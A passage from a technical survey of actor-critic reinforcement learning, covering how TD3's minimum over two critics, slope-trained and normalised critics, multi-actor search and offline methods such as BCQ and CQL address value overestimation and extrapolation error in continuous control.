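"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" proves that the values still converge to the optimal ones when the minimum is used, in a simplified setting with a finite number of states and actions and a table in place of the networks. One condition is that every action is tried infinitely often in every state, so the guarantee does not cover actions that are never tried.

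### Removing one change at a time

TD3 did far better than DDPG in 2018, but its implementation also had different network details, learning rates and exploration noise. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore tested many combinations, with ten trials of a million steps for each. These are the average returns at the end of training on four simulated robots:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
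|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without delayed updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without noise on target actions | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Retuned DDPG, none of the three | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG plus the minimum only | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
| Original DDPG | 3,163 | 1,732 | 1,521 | 816 |

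The minimum matters most on Ant, a four-legged robot. Removing it from TD3 cuts the return by 80 percent, and adding it to retuned DDPG recovers nearly all of TD3's performance. On Hopper, the minimum hardly helps by itself, but removing it from TD3 cuts the return by 44 percent, so its benefit depends on the other two changes. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, retuning accounts for most of the improvement over the original DDPG. The return is slightly higher without the minimum, but the difference of 260 is small compared with the variation between trials. The standard deviation for TD3's best scores was around 860.

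The results for the older corrections also suggest that overestimation does more damage on some tasks than on others. An actor-critic version of Double DQN, which overestimated about as much as DDPG, scored 10,307 on HalfCheetah, more than any version in the table. On Ant it scored 1,092, while double Q-learning with two actors, which overestimated less, scored 2,446. One possible reason for the difference between tasks is that the actor uses only the critic's slope, so an error that is equal for all actions in a state does not affect the actor's update.

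TD3's best average return on HalfCheetah was 9,637, compared with 1,795 for PPO and 2,347 for soft actor-critic. Fujimoto and colleagues used an early version of soft actor-critic and ran it with one update per step instead of the original four. They note that the later version, which adopted TD3's minimum over two critics, was competitive with TD3 on most tasks.

### Values that are too low

Taking the minimum of the two critics can overcorrect and make values too low. Fujimoto and colleagues accepted this risk because they argued that a policy avoids underestimated actions, so their values do not spread the way overestimates do. That argument is reasonable for choosing between actions, but the minimum applies to the action the policy has already chosen. It also enters every bootstrap target, so a value that is too low in one state lowers the targets for earlier states.

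Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, worked out when the correction goes too far. They treat the errors of the two critics as Gaussian. If both have mean ε and standard deviation σ, and their correlation is ρ, the average error of the minimum is

ε − σ √( (1 − ρ)/π )

Suppose each critic's estimate is too high by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the two critics' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the minimum of their estimates is about 1 too low on average, but at a correlation of 0.95 it is still about 0.4 too high. Taking the minimum can therefore underestimate or overestimate the value, depending on how noisy the critics are and how similar their errors are.

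When Saglam and colleagues measured TD3's values during training, the estimates started out too high and later fell below the true returns. The underestimation kept growing on Ant but levelled off on Humanoid, Swimmer and BipedalWalker. They attribute the growth to exploration, which exposes the critics to more varied rewards and so makes their estimates noisier. Their results also suggest that the two critics' errors differed enough for taking the minimum to be of some use, even though the critics shared data.

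Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates lowers values most where the critics disagree most, which is probably for actions with few trials nearby. The policy then avoids those actions, including any good ones. Such an underestimate is harder to correct than an overestimate. The actor moves toward an overestimated action, so the controller will probably execute it and observe the result, but a controller that avoids an underestimated action may never collect the data that would raise its value.

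Adding critics gives finer control over the bias but does not remove the tradeoff. In the one-state example, the minimum of three independent critics averages −0.08, which is 0.04 too low, and with ten critics it is close to −0.12. Saglam and colleagues instead use three critics in the combination

min( max(Q₁,Q₂), Q₃ )

In the example this averages −0.04, again the true value, because Q₁ already has its largest possible error at the action the actor chose. They report that the rule reduced underestimation to a negligible level and improved on TD3 in 12 simulated tasks. They also describe maxmin Q-learning, which sets the target to the minimum over randomly selected members of a larger group of critics.

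A more general formula, which Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, use to compare such methods, is

mean of the critics − β × standard deviation of the critics

With two critics and β = 1, this equals the minimum. For example, the values 0.04 and −0.12 have a mean of −0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and the mean minus the standard deviation is −0.12. Setting β to 0 gives the plain average. Some algorithms adjust β during training. TOP (tactical optimism and pessimism), for example, treats the choice of β as a bandit problem and favours the settings that have recently produced higher returns.

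A negative β makes the estimate optimistic. In the one-state example with opposite errors, β = −1 gives −a² + 0.4|a|, which peaks at 0.2 and −0.2, where one critic's value is high and the other's is low. That would be a bad estimate to bootstrap from, but it is useful for deciding what to try, since executing either action would show which critic was wrong. Some algorithms therefore train an optimistic actor to explore actions with high but doubtful predictions, and a second actor to supply the actions for the critics' targets, so that those predictions are tested instead of going directly into the targets.

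### Critics that do without the minimum

In 2024, Nauman and colleagues compared corrections of this kind with general methods for stabilising neural networks. They tested 64 variants of soft actor-critic on 14 simulated tasks: seven from the DeepMind Control Suite, mostly locomotion, and seven manipulation tasks from Meta-World. They ran each variant ten times per task at both a low and a high number of updates per step. They measured overestimation as the critic's values minus the returns from actual rollouts.

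Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer of a network to a standard mean and spread, reduced overestimation more than the minimum or either method that adjusts β. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, and periodically resetting the networks' weights were also effective. In networks with such stabilisers, adding the minimum or a similar correction often worsened performance. The minimum helped in locomotion but considerably harmed performance in manipulation. Layer normalisation performed poorly on Meta-World, and spectral normalisation was the safer choice.

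The study also found that higher overestimation was associated with lower returns on both sets of tasks. On the hardest tasks, where a simulated dog has to trot or run, the size of the critic's training gradients predicted returns better than overestimation did. So some of the damage researchers had blamed on overestimation may have come from unstable networks.

A general network technique can reduce a bias that arises from the actor's choices. In the one-state example, the bias is proportional to e², so a smoother, more accurate critic reduces it. Kim and colleagues give a further reason for using a related form of normalisation in FlashSAC. It limits the size of the features from which the critic computes its value, so an unfamiliar input cannot produce an arbitrarily large value. This caps the errors, but the critic's values for unfamiliar actions can still be wrong.

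Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, took the idea further with BRO, an algorithm based on soft actor-critic. Its critic has about five million parameters, roughly seven times the usual size, and uses layer normalisation, weight decay and periodic resets. BRO's targets use the average of the critics instead of the minimum, and restoring the minimum was among the most harmful changes they tested. Adding an optimistic actor for exploration improved performance by around 10 percent.

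They also ran BRO with different critic architectures on the dog tasks:

| Critic network | Final return | Average critic value |
|---|---|---|
| BRO's own | 764 | 58 |
| Spectral normalisation | 74 | 154 |
| Plain | 167 | 120,000 |

An episode on these tasks can earn at most 1,000, so the plain network's values were far too high. All three versions averaged the critics, which shows that dropping the minimum is safe only if something else controls the values. The version with spectral normalisation had moderate values but performed worst, so moderate values are not enough for a good policy.

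### TD3's descendants in 2025 and 2026

The 2018 scores are no longer competitive. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced SimbaV2, a version of soft actor-critic that keeps the weights and internal features of its networks at a fixed length. On five standard simulated robots, with scores scaled so that random actions get 0 and TD3 gets 1, SimbaV2 averaged 1.62 after a million steps. TD7, which adds learned representations and other improvements to TD3, averaged 1.57, soft actor-critic 0.93 and PPO 0.45. SimbaV2 uses the minimum of two critics' estimates only on two of its four groups of tasks, those where an episode can end in failure, such as a fall.

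Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *FastTD3*, kept TD3's basic design but collected data from many simulations in parallel, used minibatches of 32,768 transitions, and had the critic predict a distribution of returns instead of a single value. FastTD3 solved a range of humanoid tasks in under three hours on one graphics processor, whereas earlier algorithms had failed on many tasks in the same collection after 48 hours. Seo and colleagues also transferred a policy to a real, full-size humanoid robot, to their knowledge the first documented success with an off-policy method on such a robot.

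Their networks had no layer normalisation, and here the minimum generally did better than the average. In December 2025, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues reported in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that the average beat the minimum in improved versions of FastTD3 and its soft actor-critic counterpart, FastSAC, which did have layer normalisation. Both findings fit the earlier evidence that the minimum is most useful when nothing in the network limits its errors. Both algorithms trained humanoids to walk over rough ground in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, much faster than PPO, and FastSAC was slightly ahead of FastTD3 on several tasks.

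In the FastTD3 experiments, a reward function that produced a natural walk under PPO led FastTD3 to learn a gait with abrupt arm movements that was unfit for a real robot. Stronger penalties in the reward fixed this, but PPO trained with those penalties walked too slowly. Seo and colleagues think the difference arose because engineers had tuned the existing reward functions for PPO. The experiment does not show whether the arm movements came from errors in the critic or were a good way to earn that reward.

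By 2026 larger networks had overtaken FastTD3's small ones. Kim and colleagues argue that networks of about 200,000 parameters limit FastTD3's final performance. FlashSAC uses 2.5 million parameters and makes only two updates for every 1,024 new transitions, so its errors have fewer chances to build up through bootstrapping. On more than 60 tasks in ten simulators, it consistently outperformed PPO and strong off-policy methods. Its lead was largest on tasks with many action dimensions, such as controlling a robot hand. On simpler tasks, FlashSAC roughly matched PPO.

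Overestimation is still an active research problem. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) derives an upper bound on it and lowers the critic's values according to the randomness of the returns rather than the disagreement between critics. This leaves the disagreement free to guide exploration. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives less weight to unreliable training samples, using a method that can be added to DDPG, TD3 or soft actor-critic. *QF3* (2026) trains flow policies but still trains its critic as TD3 does. A core difficulty, according to the paper, is that actor updates "can chase critic overestimates" towards actions where the critic is unreliable.

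## Wrong slopes and local peaks in the learned critic

Overestimation concerns how high the critic's values are, but the actor uses only their slope. Training fits the values, which can be accurate while the slope is wrong, as the earlier example of a rippled critic showed. A finer ripple, 0.01 × sin(1000a), changes no value by more than 0.01 but changes the slope by up to 10. Even a correct slope leads only uphill, so an actor can stop on a low peak while a much better action lies across a valley.

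### Exact values with the wrong slope

So fine a ripple is artificial, but smooth critics can make the same mistake. In the earlier example with three tried actions, −0.2, 0 and 0.2, each reward equalled the action. The line Q(a) = a fits those trials exactly, and so does

Q(a) = a + 50a(a² − 0.04)

because the added term is zero at all three actions. At 0 the slope of this curve is −1 instead of 1, so an actor that starts there moves the wrong way. It stops at about −0.08, where the critic predicts a reward of 0.05 and the true reward is −0.08.

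Saglam and Kalogerias (2024) point out in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* that a function can pass through any finite number of samples and still have arbitrary slopes there. They call it an open problem whether the deep critics in methods such as DDPG and TD3 learn accurate slopes anyway.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, proved that the slope error is what matters. The true policy gradient and the critic's version of it are averages over the same states, and both multiply the actor's Jacobian by a slope. Subtracting one from the other gives

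error in the policy gradient ≤ L/(1 − γ) × average slope error at the policy's actions

where L limits how strongly the policy's output responds to its weights. The value error does not appear.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski then measured slopes on the pendulum. They fixed a randomly initialised actor, trained critics for it in two ways, and compared each critic's slopes with the true ones, computed by differentiating the simulator's physics along whole trajectories. A critic trained on slopes as well as values predicted the slopes with steadily increasing accuracy, while one trained on values alone failed completely to predict them. They were surprised that ordinary methods still learn reasonable policies with critics of the second kind.

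The test may exaggerate the problem. According to the published pseudocode, the critics train on simulated transitions in which the action is the policy's output, so the values-only critic gets little information about the return from a slightly different torque in the same state. Exploration noise supplies more of this information in ordinary DDPG and TD3.

### Training the slope directly

The slope-trained critic belongs to D'Oro and Jaśkowski's algorithm, MAGE (model-based action-gradient estimator). Ordinary training reduces the gap between the critic's value and its bootstrap target:

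δ = r(s,a) + γQ(s′,μ(s′)) − Q(s,a)

MAGE also reduces the derivative of this gap with respect to the action. The critic's target slope is then the action's direct effect on the reward plus γ times its effect on the next state's value. Suppose that, at a torque of 1.2, the rod's next angular velocity rises by 0.15 per newton metre, and the next state's value rises by 20 per unit of angular velocity. The pendulum's reward falls by 0.0024 per newton metre at that torque, so the target slope is −0.0024 + 0.99 × 0.15 × 20, or about 2.97.

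This calculation requires knowing how the next state depends on the action, which MAGE learns from experience using eight neural networks that model the physics. The calculation also requires the derivative of the reward, though a learned reward function worked almost as well as the true one. Training on slopes alone failed because the critic quickly became almost flat everywhere, for reasons D'Oro and Jaśkowski could not identify. MAGE therefore keeps the usual value error in its loss, with a weight of 0.2 in the main experiments.

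During the first 100,000 steps on standard simulated tasks, MAGE learned at least as fast as TD3, a version of TD3 with ten updates per step, and a version that used the same physics model but trained only on values. The last comparison is the most informative because it isolates the slope term. The long-run evidence is weaker. On HalfCheetah, MAGE's best average return was 9,661 after three million steps. D'Oro and Jaśkowski compare this with 9,637 for TD3, which they say took ten million steps, but the 2018 TD3 paper reported that figure for runs of one million steps.

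MAGE trains the critic towards a single slope for each action, although in a noisy environment the same action can have different effects. *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) instead trains the critic to produce random samples of the return. Each sample has its own slope, and training matches the joint distribution of returns and slopes to a bootstrapped one. A second network that generates random next states and rewards replaces MAGE's physics model.

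They first tried this on a point mass in a square box, where one of several locations, chosen at random in each episode, gives a bonus. As the number of locations grew, their method outperformed all the others, while MAGE's approach had no clear advantage over critics trained without slopes. They then tested six simulated robot tasks with ten runs each. In one version, they multiplied the controller's observations by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, fixed for each episode. Their method beat every competitor on three of the six tasks, and MAGE's performance dropped sharply on the two-legged walker and the humanoid. Their method also led on three of the six when they added random disturbances to positions and velocities. Without noise, it only matched the alternatives, including a TD3 variant trained on values alone, so better slope training doesn't always produce a better policy.

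Debes and Tuytelaars also show why slopes are harder to bootstrap than values. Each round of exact bootstrapping shrinks errors in the values by a factor of γ. For their combination of returns and slopes, the factor is γκ, where κ is larger if the physics and the policy react strongly to small changes. When γ is 0.99, even a κ of 1.02 puts the product above 1, and the proof of convergence no longer applies. If the physics itself is that sensitive, the only remedy they see is a smaller γ, which makes the critic more short-sighted.

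### Measuring the slope over a wider interval

A cheaper repair leaves the critic's training alone and changes how the actor reads the slope. Saglam and Kalogerias query the critic at the policy's action a and at a nearby random action, then estimate the slope as

[ Q(s, a + hu) − Q(s,a) ] / h × u

where u is standard Gaussian noise and h sets the distance. For h = 0.1, the ripple of 0.01 × sin(1000a) can change the difference between the two values by at most 0.02. The resulting slope error is at most 0.2 times the size of u, and it averages out almost entirely over many draws.

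The choice of h involves a compromise. Apart from constant factors, they prove that the error in the policy gradient is at most

ε/h + Gh

where ε is the critic's typical value error at the nearby actions and G measures how quickly the true slope changes. If ε is 0.01 and G is 1, the sum is 0.2 at h = 0.1 but about 1 at h = 0.01 or h = 1. Here, unlike in the bound for ordinary critic gradients, better values do guarantee a better update.

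They built this estimate into TD3 and called the result oCPG. In early trials, performance fell as h dropped below 0.1. With h at 0.1 and ten runs per task, oCPG was significantly better than both TD3 and soft actor-critic on three of six tasks and roughly level on the others. On Ant, it averaged 5,285 against 4,225 for TD3. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute the gain to the new gradient because, they say, they changed nothing else, but they list a learning rate for oCPG's actor that is one sixth of TD3's, which could explain part of the difference.

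Na and Lee examined a toy problem in which the true slope cannot guide the actor. The problem has one state and actions from −1 to 1, with a reward of 1 in a narrow interval around 0.5 and zero elsewhere. The true value function is therefore flat except for a jump at each edge of the interval. DDPG's critic learned an irregular surface, so most of the slopes an actor would follow came from the network rather than the task.

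Soft DDPG draws 50 actions around the policy's output with a standard deviation of 0.2, scores them with the critic, and moves the policy towards the better ones. The critic's training targets average over the same kind of noise. If the rewarded interval runs from 0.45 to 0.55 and the critic is exact, the ordinary slope at an action of 0.3 is zero, but the average reward of the noisy actions rises at a rate of 0.59 as the policy's output increases. At −0.5 the rate is only about 0.00002. Smoothing therefore gives the policy a usable slope towards a reward it has not reached, but only within a few standard deviations.

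Na and Lee replaced the rewards of seven simulated robots with stepwise ones and ran each method five times. Soft DDPG scored higher than DDPG on six of the seven. On the two-legged walker, which earned 2 points for each 0.2 units of forward progress, Soft DDPG averaged 80 points and DDPG averaged 13. The exception was the humanoid, where Soft DDPG scored 144 and DDPG scored 580. With the original smooth rewards, Soft DDPG did worse than DDPG on five of the seven robots. Na and Lee compared Soft DDPG only with plain DDPG, so these results don't show whether it would improve on TD3, which already adds noise to its target actions.

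### Local peaks

D'Oro and Jaśkowski write that "an actor can only be as good as allowed by its critic", but an actor can also do much worse than its critic allows if it stops at a local peak. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*. They used restricted versions of standard robot tasks, in which only actions inside certain spheres in the action space have any effect. Good actions can then lie far apart, separated by regions of useless ones.

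The SAVO algorithm trains several actors in sequence. Suppose the critic has peaks of height 2, 4 and 7, and the first actor stops at 2. For the second actor, SAVO raises every value below 2 to 2, which removes the low peaks and fills in the valleys. A filled valley has no slope to follow, so SAVO trains another network to approximate the new surface smoothly, with most emphasis on high-value actions. If the second actor reaches the peak at 4, SAVO raises every value below 4 to 4 for the third. The controller then executes whichever of the actors' proposed actions has the highest value under the original critic.

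The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that separates the actor's search from the critic's accuracy. Jain and colleagues trained SAVO with three actors until it performed optimally, then removed the two additional actors and kept the critic, and performance fell substantially. The critic already gave high values to better actions, but the remaining actor could not reach them by following the critic's slope.

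Across seven tasks with ten runs each, SAVO consistently outperformed both TD3 and a version of TD3 that also considered random actions near the actor's output. It also learned faster than TD3 on three tasks with a simulated robot hand, where a slight change of grip can make the hand drop the object. Soft actor-critic did better than TD3 but worse than SAVO, and its broader policy could also get stuck. Periodically resetting TD3's networks did not help. But on the ordinary, unrestricted tasks, a single actor did as well as SAVO. When Jain and colleagues plotted the critic for the standard one-legged hopper, they found an uphill path to the best action.

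They also removed the noise that TD3 adds to its target actions, which was one of the most important changes in their tests. In their tasks, neighbouring actions can have very different values, so averaging over them hides real but narrow peaks. Na and Lee, by contrast, added such noise to cope with narrow rewards. The disagreement is partly a matter of scale, since noise helps a policy find a peak from nearby but makes the peak look lower.

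Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025), in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, dispense with the actor. Their algorithm, Q3C, has a network propose a set of actions for each state, called control points, and estimate a value for each. The critic's value for any other action is a weighted average of these estimates, with nearby control points counting more:

wᵢ = 1 / ( |a − aᵢ|² + c × (Q_max − Qᵢ) )

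Here aᵢ and Qᵢ are a control point and its value, Q_max is the highest of the values, and c controls the smoothing. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest component, so the critic's highest value always lies at a control point. The controller compares the control points and executes the best. If training raises the value of a distant control point above the rest, the policy jumps straight there without having to cross the valley.

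Q3C roughly matched TD3 on standard tasks and consistently outperformed actor-critic methods when only some actions were allowed. This agrees with the results for SAVO, but the two findings are not fully independent, because the papers share authors and both use tasks designed to create separate peaks. A more thorough search also has a drawback, because it can find the critic's false peaks as easily as its real ones. Both algorithms keep TD3's pair of critics to limit overestimation.

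### The surface beyond the data

Where no actions have been tried, the critic's shape depends on the network's design. Most critics use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero for negative ones. A network of such units is piecewise linear, so beyond its last bend it continues in a straight line. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) identifies this linear extrapolation as a key cause of wrong values outside the data. If the line slopes upwards, the critic's gradient keeps pushing the actor further from the actions it has tried.

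The motor's range does limit how far the actor can go. Actor networks usually end in tanh, which keeps the action within that range, so an actor on a steadily rising critic approaches the limit and stays there. Even if new data reverses the critic's slope, the actor can be slow to come back, because at an output of 0.999 it responds to the slope only one five-hundredth as strongly as at zero. Q3C has no actor, but Korkmaz and colleagues found that its control points also tended to gather near the limits, and they added a penalty to spread them out.

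A network can also have a built-in limit on its slope. If a critic has three layers and none can more than double a change in its input, the slope cannot exceed 8. Spectral normalisation imposes limits of this kind. A limit of 8 would rule out the ripple with a slope of 10, but it would also prevent the critic from representing a real cliff accurately.

Layer normalisation limits the values instead, as Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) explain in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*. The critic's last step computes a weighted sum of features, with weights w. Layer normalisation gives the feature vector a fixed length, and the ReLU that follows cannot make it longer. The sum therefore cannot exceed the length of the vector w times a constant that depends on the number of features. This holds for every state and action, including those far from any data.

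Ball and colleagues illustrated the effect of layer normalisation by training small networks on points inside a circle of radius 0.5, with each point's distance from the centre as the target. Outside the circle, an ordinary network's predictions grew without limit, while those of a network with layer normalisation stayed bounded. In their main experiments, soft actor-critic drew half of each minibatch from previously collected data and half from its own experience. On difficult tasks, the critic's values diverged without layer normalisation but not with it. They chose layer normalisation partly because it leaves the policy free to move away from the old data and find valuable actions it might otherwise miss.

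Training can raise the bound by increasing the length of w, and a bounded critic can still slope upwards all the way to the edge of the motor's range. With a normalised layer, the slope falls with the inverse square of the distance once actions are far from the data, but actions between −1 and 1 may never get that far.

*Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later tested the technique on TD3+BC, which is TD3 with a behavioural cloning term, using existing data from two simulated robots. It reports that, over three runs per robot, normalising the critic made training faster and more stable, and normalising the actor as well helped further. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* argues that bounding the critic's values is not enough when the policy cannot collect new data, because the values also need to decrease outside the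 data. Its method scales the rewards used to train a layer-normalised critic and teaches the critic to give low values to actions far outside the motor's range, such as a torque of 20 newton metres for a motor limited to 2. This penalty encourages the critic's surface to slope downwards away from the data.

### How far the actor moves between critic updates

A single update moves the actor very little. In the earlier example, a slope of 3 raised the torque by 0.006 newton metres. If the slope stayed the same, moving from 0.5 to 1.8 would take 217 updates. DDPG usually makes one actor update per time step, so this is little more than one 200-step episode of the pendulum. TD3 updates its actor half as often and would need just over two episodes. The rod might never return to that state in that time. The critic would have had at least 217 updates, but if the rod didn't return, any change to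 the critic's slope in that state would have to come from data gathered in other states.

The distance also depends on the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the critic's slope ten times as steep, and with plain gradient ascent the same move would take only 22 updates. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced TD3+BC, therefore divides the critic's term by the average size of its values. Many implementations use the optimiser Adam, which removes much of this effect by rescaling each weight's gradient by its recent size. The slope alone also doesn't determine how far away the peak is. *Quasi-Newton Compatible Actor-Critic for Deterministic Policies* (Bahari Kordabad, Brandner and colleagues, 2025) uses a quadratic critic that adds an estimate of curvature to the compatible critic's slope, so the actor can take longer steps where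 the surface curves gently.

The direction in which the torque moves in one state also depends on the critic's slopes in other states, because all states share the actor's weights. Suppose the slope is zero in state A and 3 in a similar state B, and the weight from the example affects the torque equally in both. An update on B raises both torques by 0.006. Such updates can move the actor off a local peak in A. They can also move it to a torque that the controller has never applied in A, even if the critic's slope in A points the other way.

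## Learning with and without the chance to try the chosen action

When an actor moves to a torque that the critic overrates, the controller usually applies that torque soon afterwards, and the critic then trains on the result. Online learning can therefore correct the errors that the actor exploits. Researchers have tested how much the algorithms depend on this correction by removing it, either by training on a fixed dataset or by making so many updates between trials that new results arrive too slowly to correct the critic.

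### How a trial corrects the critic

Suppose the rod hangs straight down at rest. The critic correctly values a torque of 0.5 at −150, but it values a torque of 1.8 at −130 when the true value is −160. Its estimates keep rising as the torque increases from 0.5 to 1.8, so repeated updates move the actor to 1.8. When the rod next hangs in this position, the controller applies 1.8 plus exploration noise, perhaps 1.7 one time and 1.9 another.

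Each trial adds a transition to the replay buffer. The observed reward is about −9.9, almost the same as for any other torque, so the useful information is in the next state. If the critic values that state at −151.6, the target for the torque is −9.9 + 0.99 × −151.6, or about −160. Training on such transitions lowers the critic's values near 1.8, while older data keeps the value at 0.5 near −150. The slope at the actor's torque changes from positive to negative, so further updates move the actor back.

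Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this process corrective feedback in *DisCor*. A buffer full of old data can delay it. DDPG draws 64 transitions per update from a buffer of a million, so a new transition waits about 15,600 updates on average before training first uses it. At one update per time step, that is 78 episodes of the pendulum. If the actor keeps choosing 1.8, training uses one of the results sooner, because similar transitions accumulate in the buffer.

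More updates per step would use the new transition sooner, but they would also let the actor move further between trials. In the earlier example, the actor took 217 updates to move from 0.5 to 1.8. At 32 updates per step, that would take seven steps.

Even trying the action repeatedly may not remove the error if the critic also overrates the next state. *DisCor* illustrates this with a tree of seven states, in which every episode starts at the root and ends with a reward at one of four leaves. The controller reaches any given leaf in only a quarter of episodes on average, so training can copy wrong leaf values up the tree faster than it corrects them. Because the critic uses the same weights for every state, these updates can also make correct values wrong.

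Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in small test problems where the algorithm could train on every possible transition. Errors tended to grow for long periods in the states that the policy visited most. In a bandit problem, where the target is the true reward, visits reduced the errors until training converged. Trying an action is thus a more dependable check on its immediate reward than on its long-term value. Kumar and colleagues' remedy gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong. On robot manipulation tasks, its final success rate was 50 percent higher than soft actor-critic's.

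### Training on another agent's actions

Extrapolation error is the critic's error at states and actions that the data does not cover. The term comes from Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, who trained DDPG agents that could never act. They used three kinds of data from the simulated one-legged hopper:

- **A finished buffer.** Another DDPG agent had trained for a million steps with strong exploration noise, and the new agent received all its transitions.
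- **Expert data.** A fully trained agent had collected a million transitions.
- **A shared buffer.** Two DDPG agents trained at the same time on the same transitions, but only one of them acted.

The agents that could not act did much worse than the ones that had collected the data. With the finished buffer, the critic's values were highly unstable despite the variety of actions. With expert data, the actor soon chose actions that the expert would not have taken, the values diverged, and the agent failed to learn.

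The most informative comparison is the one with the shared buffer, where both agents used the same algorithm and data. The passive agent did far worse in every trial. Its value estimates diverged, while the acting agent's stayed stable. The agents differed only in their random starting weights and in whose actions the controller executed. Each critic presumably had its own errors. When the acting agent's actor moved to an overrated action, the result entered the buffer, but when the passive agent's actor did so, the buffer received the result of some other action.

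### How bootstrapping compounds the error

A one-state problem shows how values can diverge. No reward exceeds 1, so with γ = 0.99 no return can exceed 100. Actions go up to 2, but the dataset contains only the action 1, which earned a reward of 1. The critic is a straight line, Q(a) = wa.

As long as w is positive, the actor moves to 2, where the critic's value is 2w. The target for the stored action is then 1 + 0.99 × 2w, and fitting it gives

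w ← 1 + 1.98w

Starting from zero, w becomes 1, then 2.98, then 6.9. On the seventh round it passes 120, more than any possible return. It grows because the line gives the chosen action twice the value of the tried one, and discounting removes only one percent. If the dataset had contained the action 2 instead, each round would have multiplied the old value by 0.99, and the estimate would have settled at the true return.

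A policy can also fail when the critic's values are correct on the data. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a problem with two states and two actions, in which the dataset contains the best action for each state. Their example algorithm values an action by averaging its trials in similar states. Because the dataset has only one trial of each action, the algorithm gives each action the same value in both states. If γ is 0.99, it values the action tried in the first state at 50.25 and the action tried in the second at 49.75. Both values are correct in the states where the actions were tried. But in the second state the policy chooses the first action, which earns nothing there.

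To separate these effects, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the shared-buffer experiment with Double DQN on 57 Atari games. Double DQN has no actor and no critic gradient. It compares the values of a few discrete actions and usually takes the action with the highest value. The passive agent still generally failed to learn, so the failure does not require a critic gradient. On average, the passive agent disagreed with the acting agent about the best action in more than three quarters of states.

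Ostrovski and colleagues next trained the passive network on targets computed by the acting agent's network. It no longer overestimated values relative to the acting agent, but the gap in performance shrank only slightly. The passive agent failed even when they started it as an exact copy of a trained agent and fitted it to observed returns, without bootstrapping. They conclude that the problem arises because a network trained on too narrow a range of actions gives wrong values to the rest, and that bootstrapping only amplifies it.

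In these games, the passive agent improved when the acting agent explored more, and got worse when it made more updates on the same data. Training on data from its own actions helped most. When 10 to 20 percent of its data came from this source, the gap between the two agents shrank substantially, and at 50 percent it disappeared.

A slightly wrong action can lead the agent into states missing from the data, where it makes further mistakes, so poor performance alone doesn't show whether the trouble began with an untried action in a familiar state or with an unfamiliar state. But DDPG moved away from the expert's actions and its value estimates diverged, which shows that an actor can choose actions the data doesn't cover.

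### Restricting the actions: BCQ

An agent that cannot try its chosen actions can avoid those missing from its data. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this works in finite problems where an action in a given state always has the same result. In these problems, a dataset of complete episodes is enough to calculate the exact value of any policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. The best such policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data, from any recorded state.

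With continuous actions, exact repeats are too rare for this, so their practical algorithm, BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning), looks for similar actions instead. It trains a generative network to imitate the data and draws n candidate actions from it. A second network, ξ, may shift each candidate by at most Φ. The policy then chooses the candidate with the highest critic value:

π(s) = the best of aᵢ + ξ(s,aᵢ), with each aᵢ drawn from the imitating network

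BCQ trains ξ with the critic gradient, as in DDPG, but Φ limits how far that gradient can change an action. BCQ is imitation when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and it searches all actions for the highest value when n is very large and Φ covers the whole range of actions.

BCQ also makes its bootstrap targets cautious. It trains two critics and values each candidate in the next state at

λ × lower value + (1 − λ) × higher value

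With λ at 0.75, values of −150 and −158 give −156. This lowers the values of states where the critics disagree.

BCQ matched or beat the data-collecting policy in all three settings, though plain imitation did better than BCQ on expert data. BCQ clearly outperformed a noisy demonstrator that acted at random 30 percent of the time. When Fujimoto and colleagues increased Φ on expert data, performance fell and the values became less stable. This is useful evidence because they changed only how far the actor could follow the critic away from the data.

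They also tried to detect untried actions by measuring how much critics disagreed. They trained 4 or 10 critics and had the policy choose the actions whose estimated values varied least between them. The values stayed stable, but the policy did not keep to the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ. Critics can evidently give similar values to actions that are absent from their training data.

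Even after BCQ's early results, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported that existing offline algorithms trained on data from a single policy did not outperform that policy.

### Lowering the values of untried actions: CQL

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the critic and left the actor free to choose any action. Their algorithm, CQL, adds a penalty to the usual training error:

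α × ( log Σ exp Q(s,a) − average Q(s,a) of the stored actions ) + ½ × squared bootstrap error

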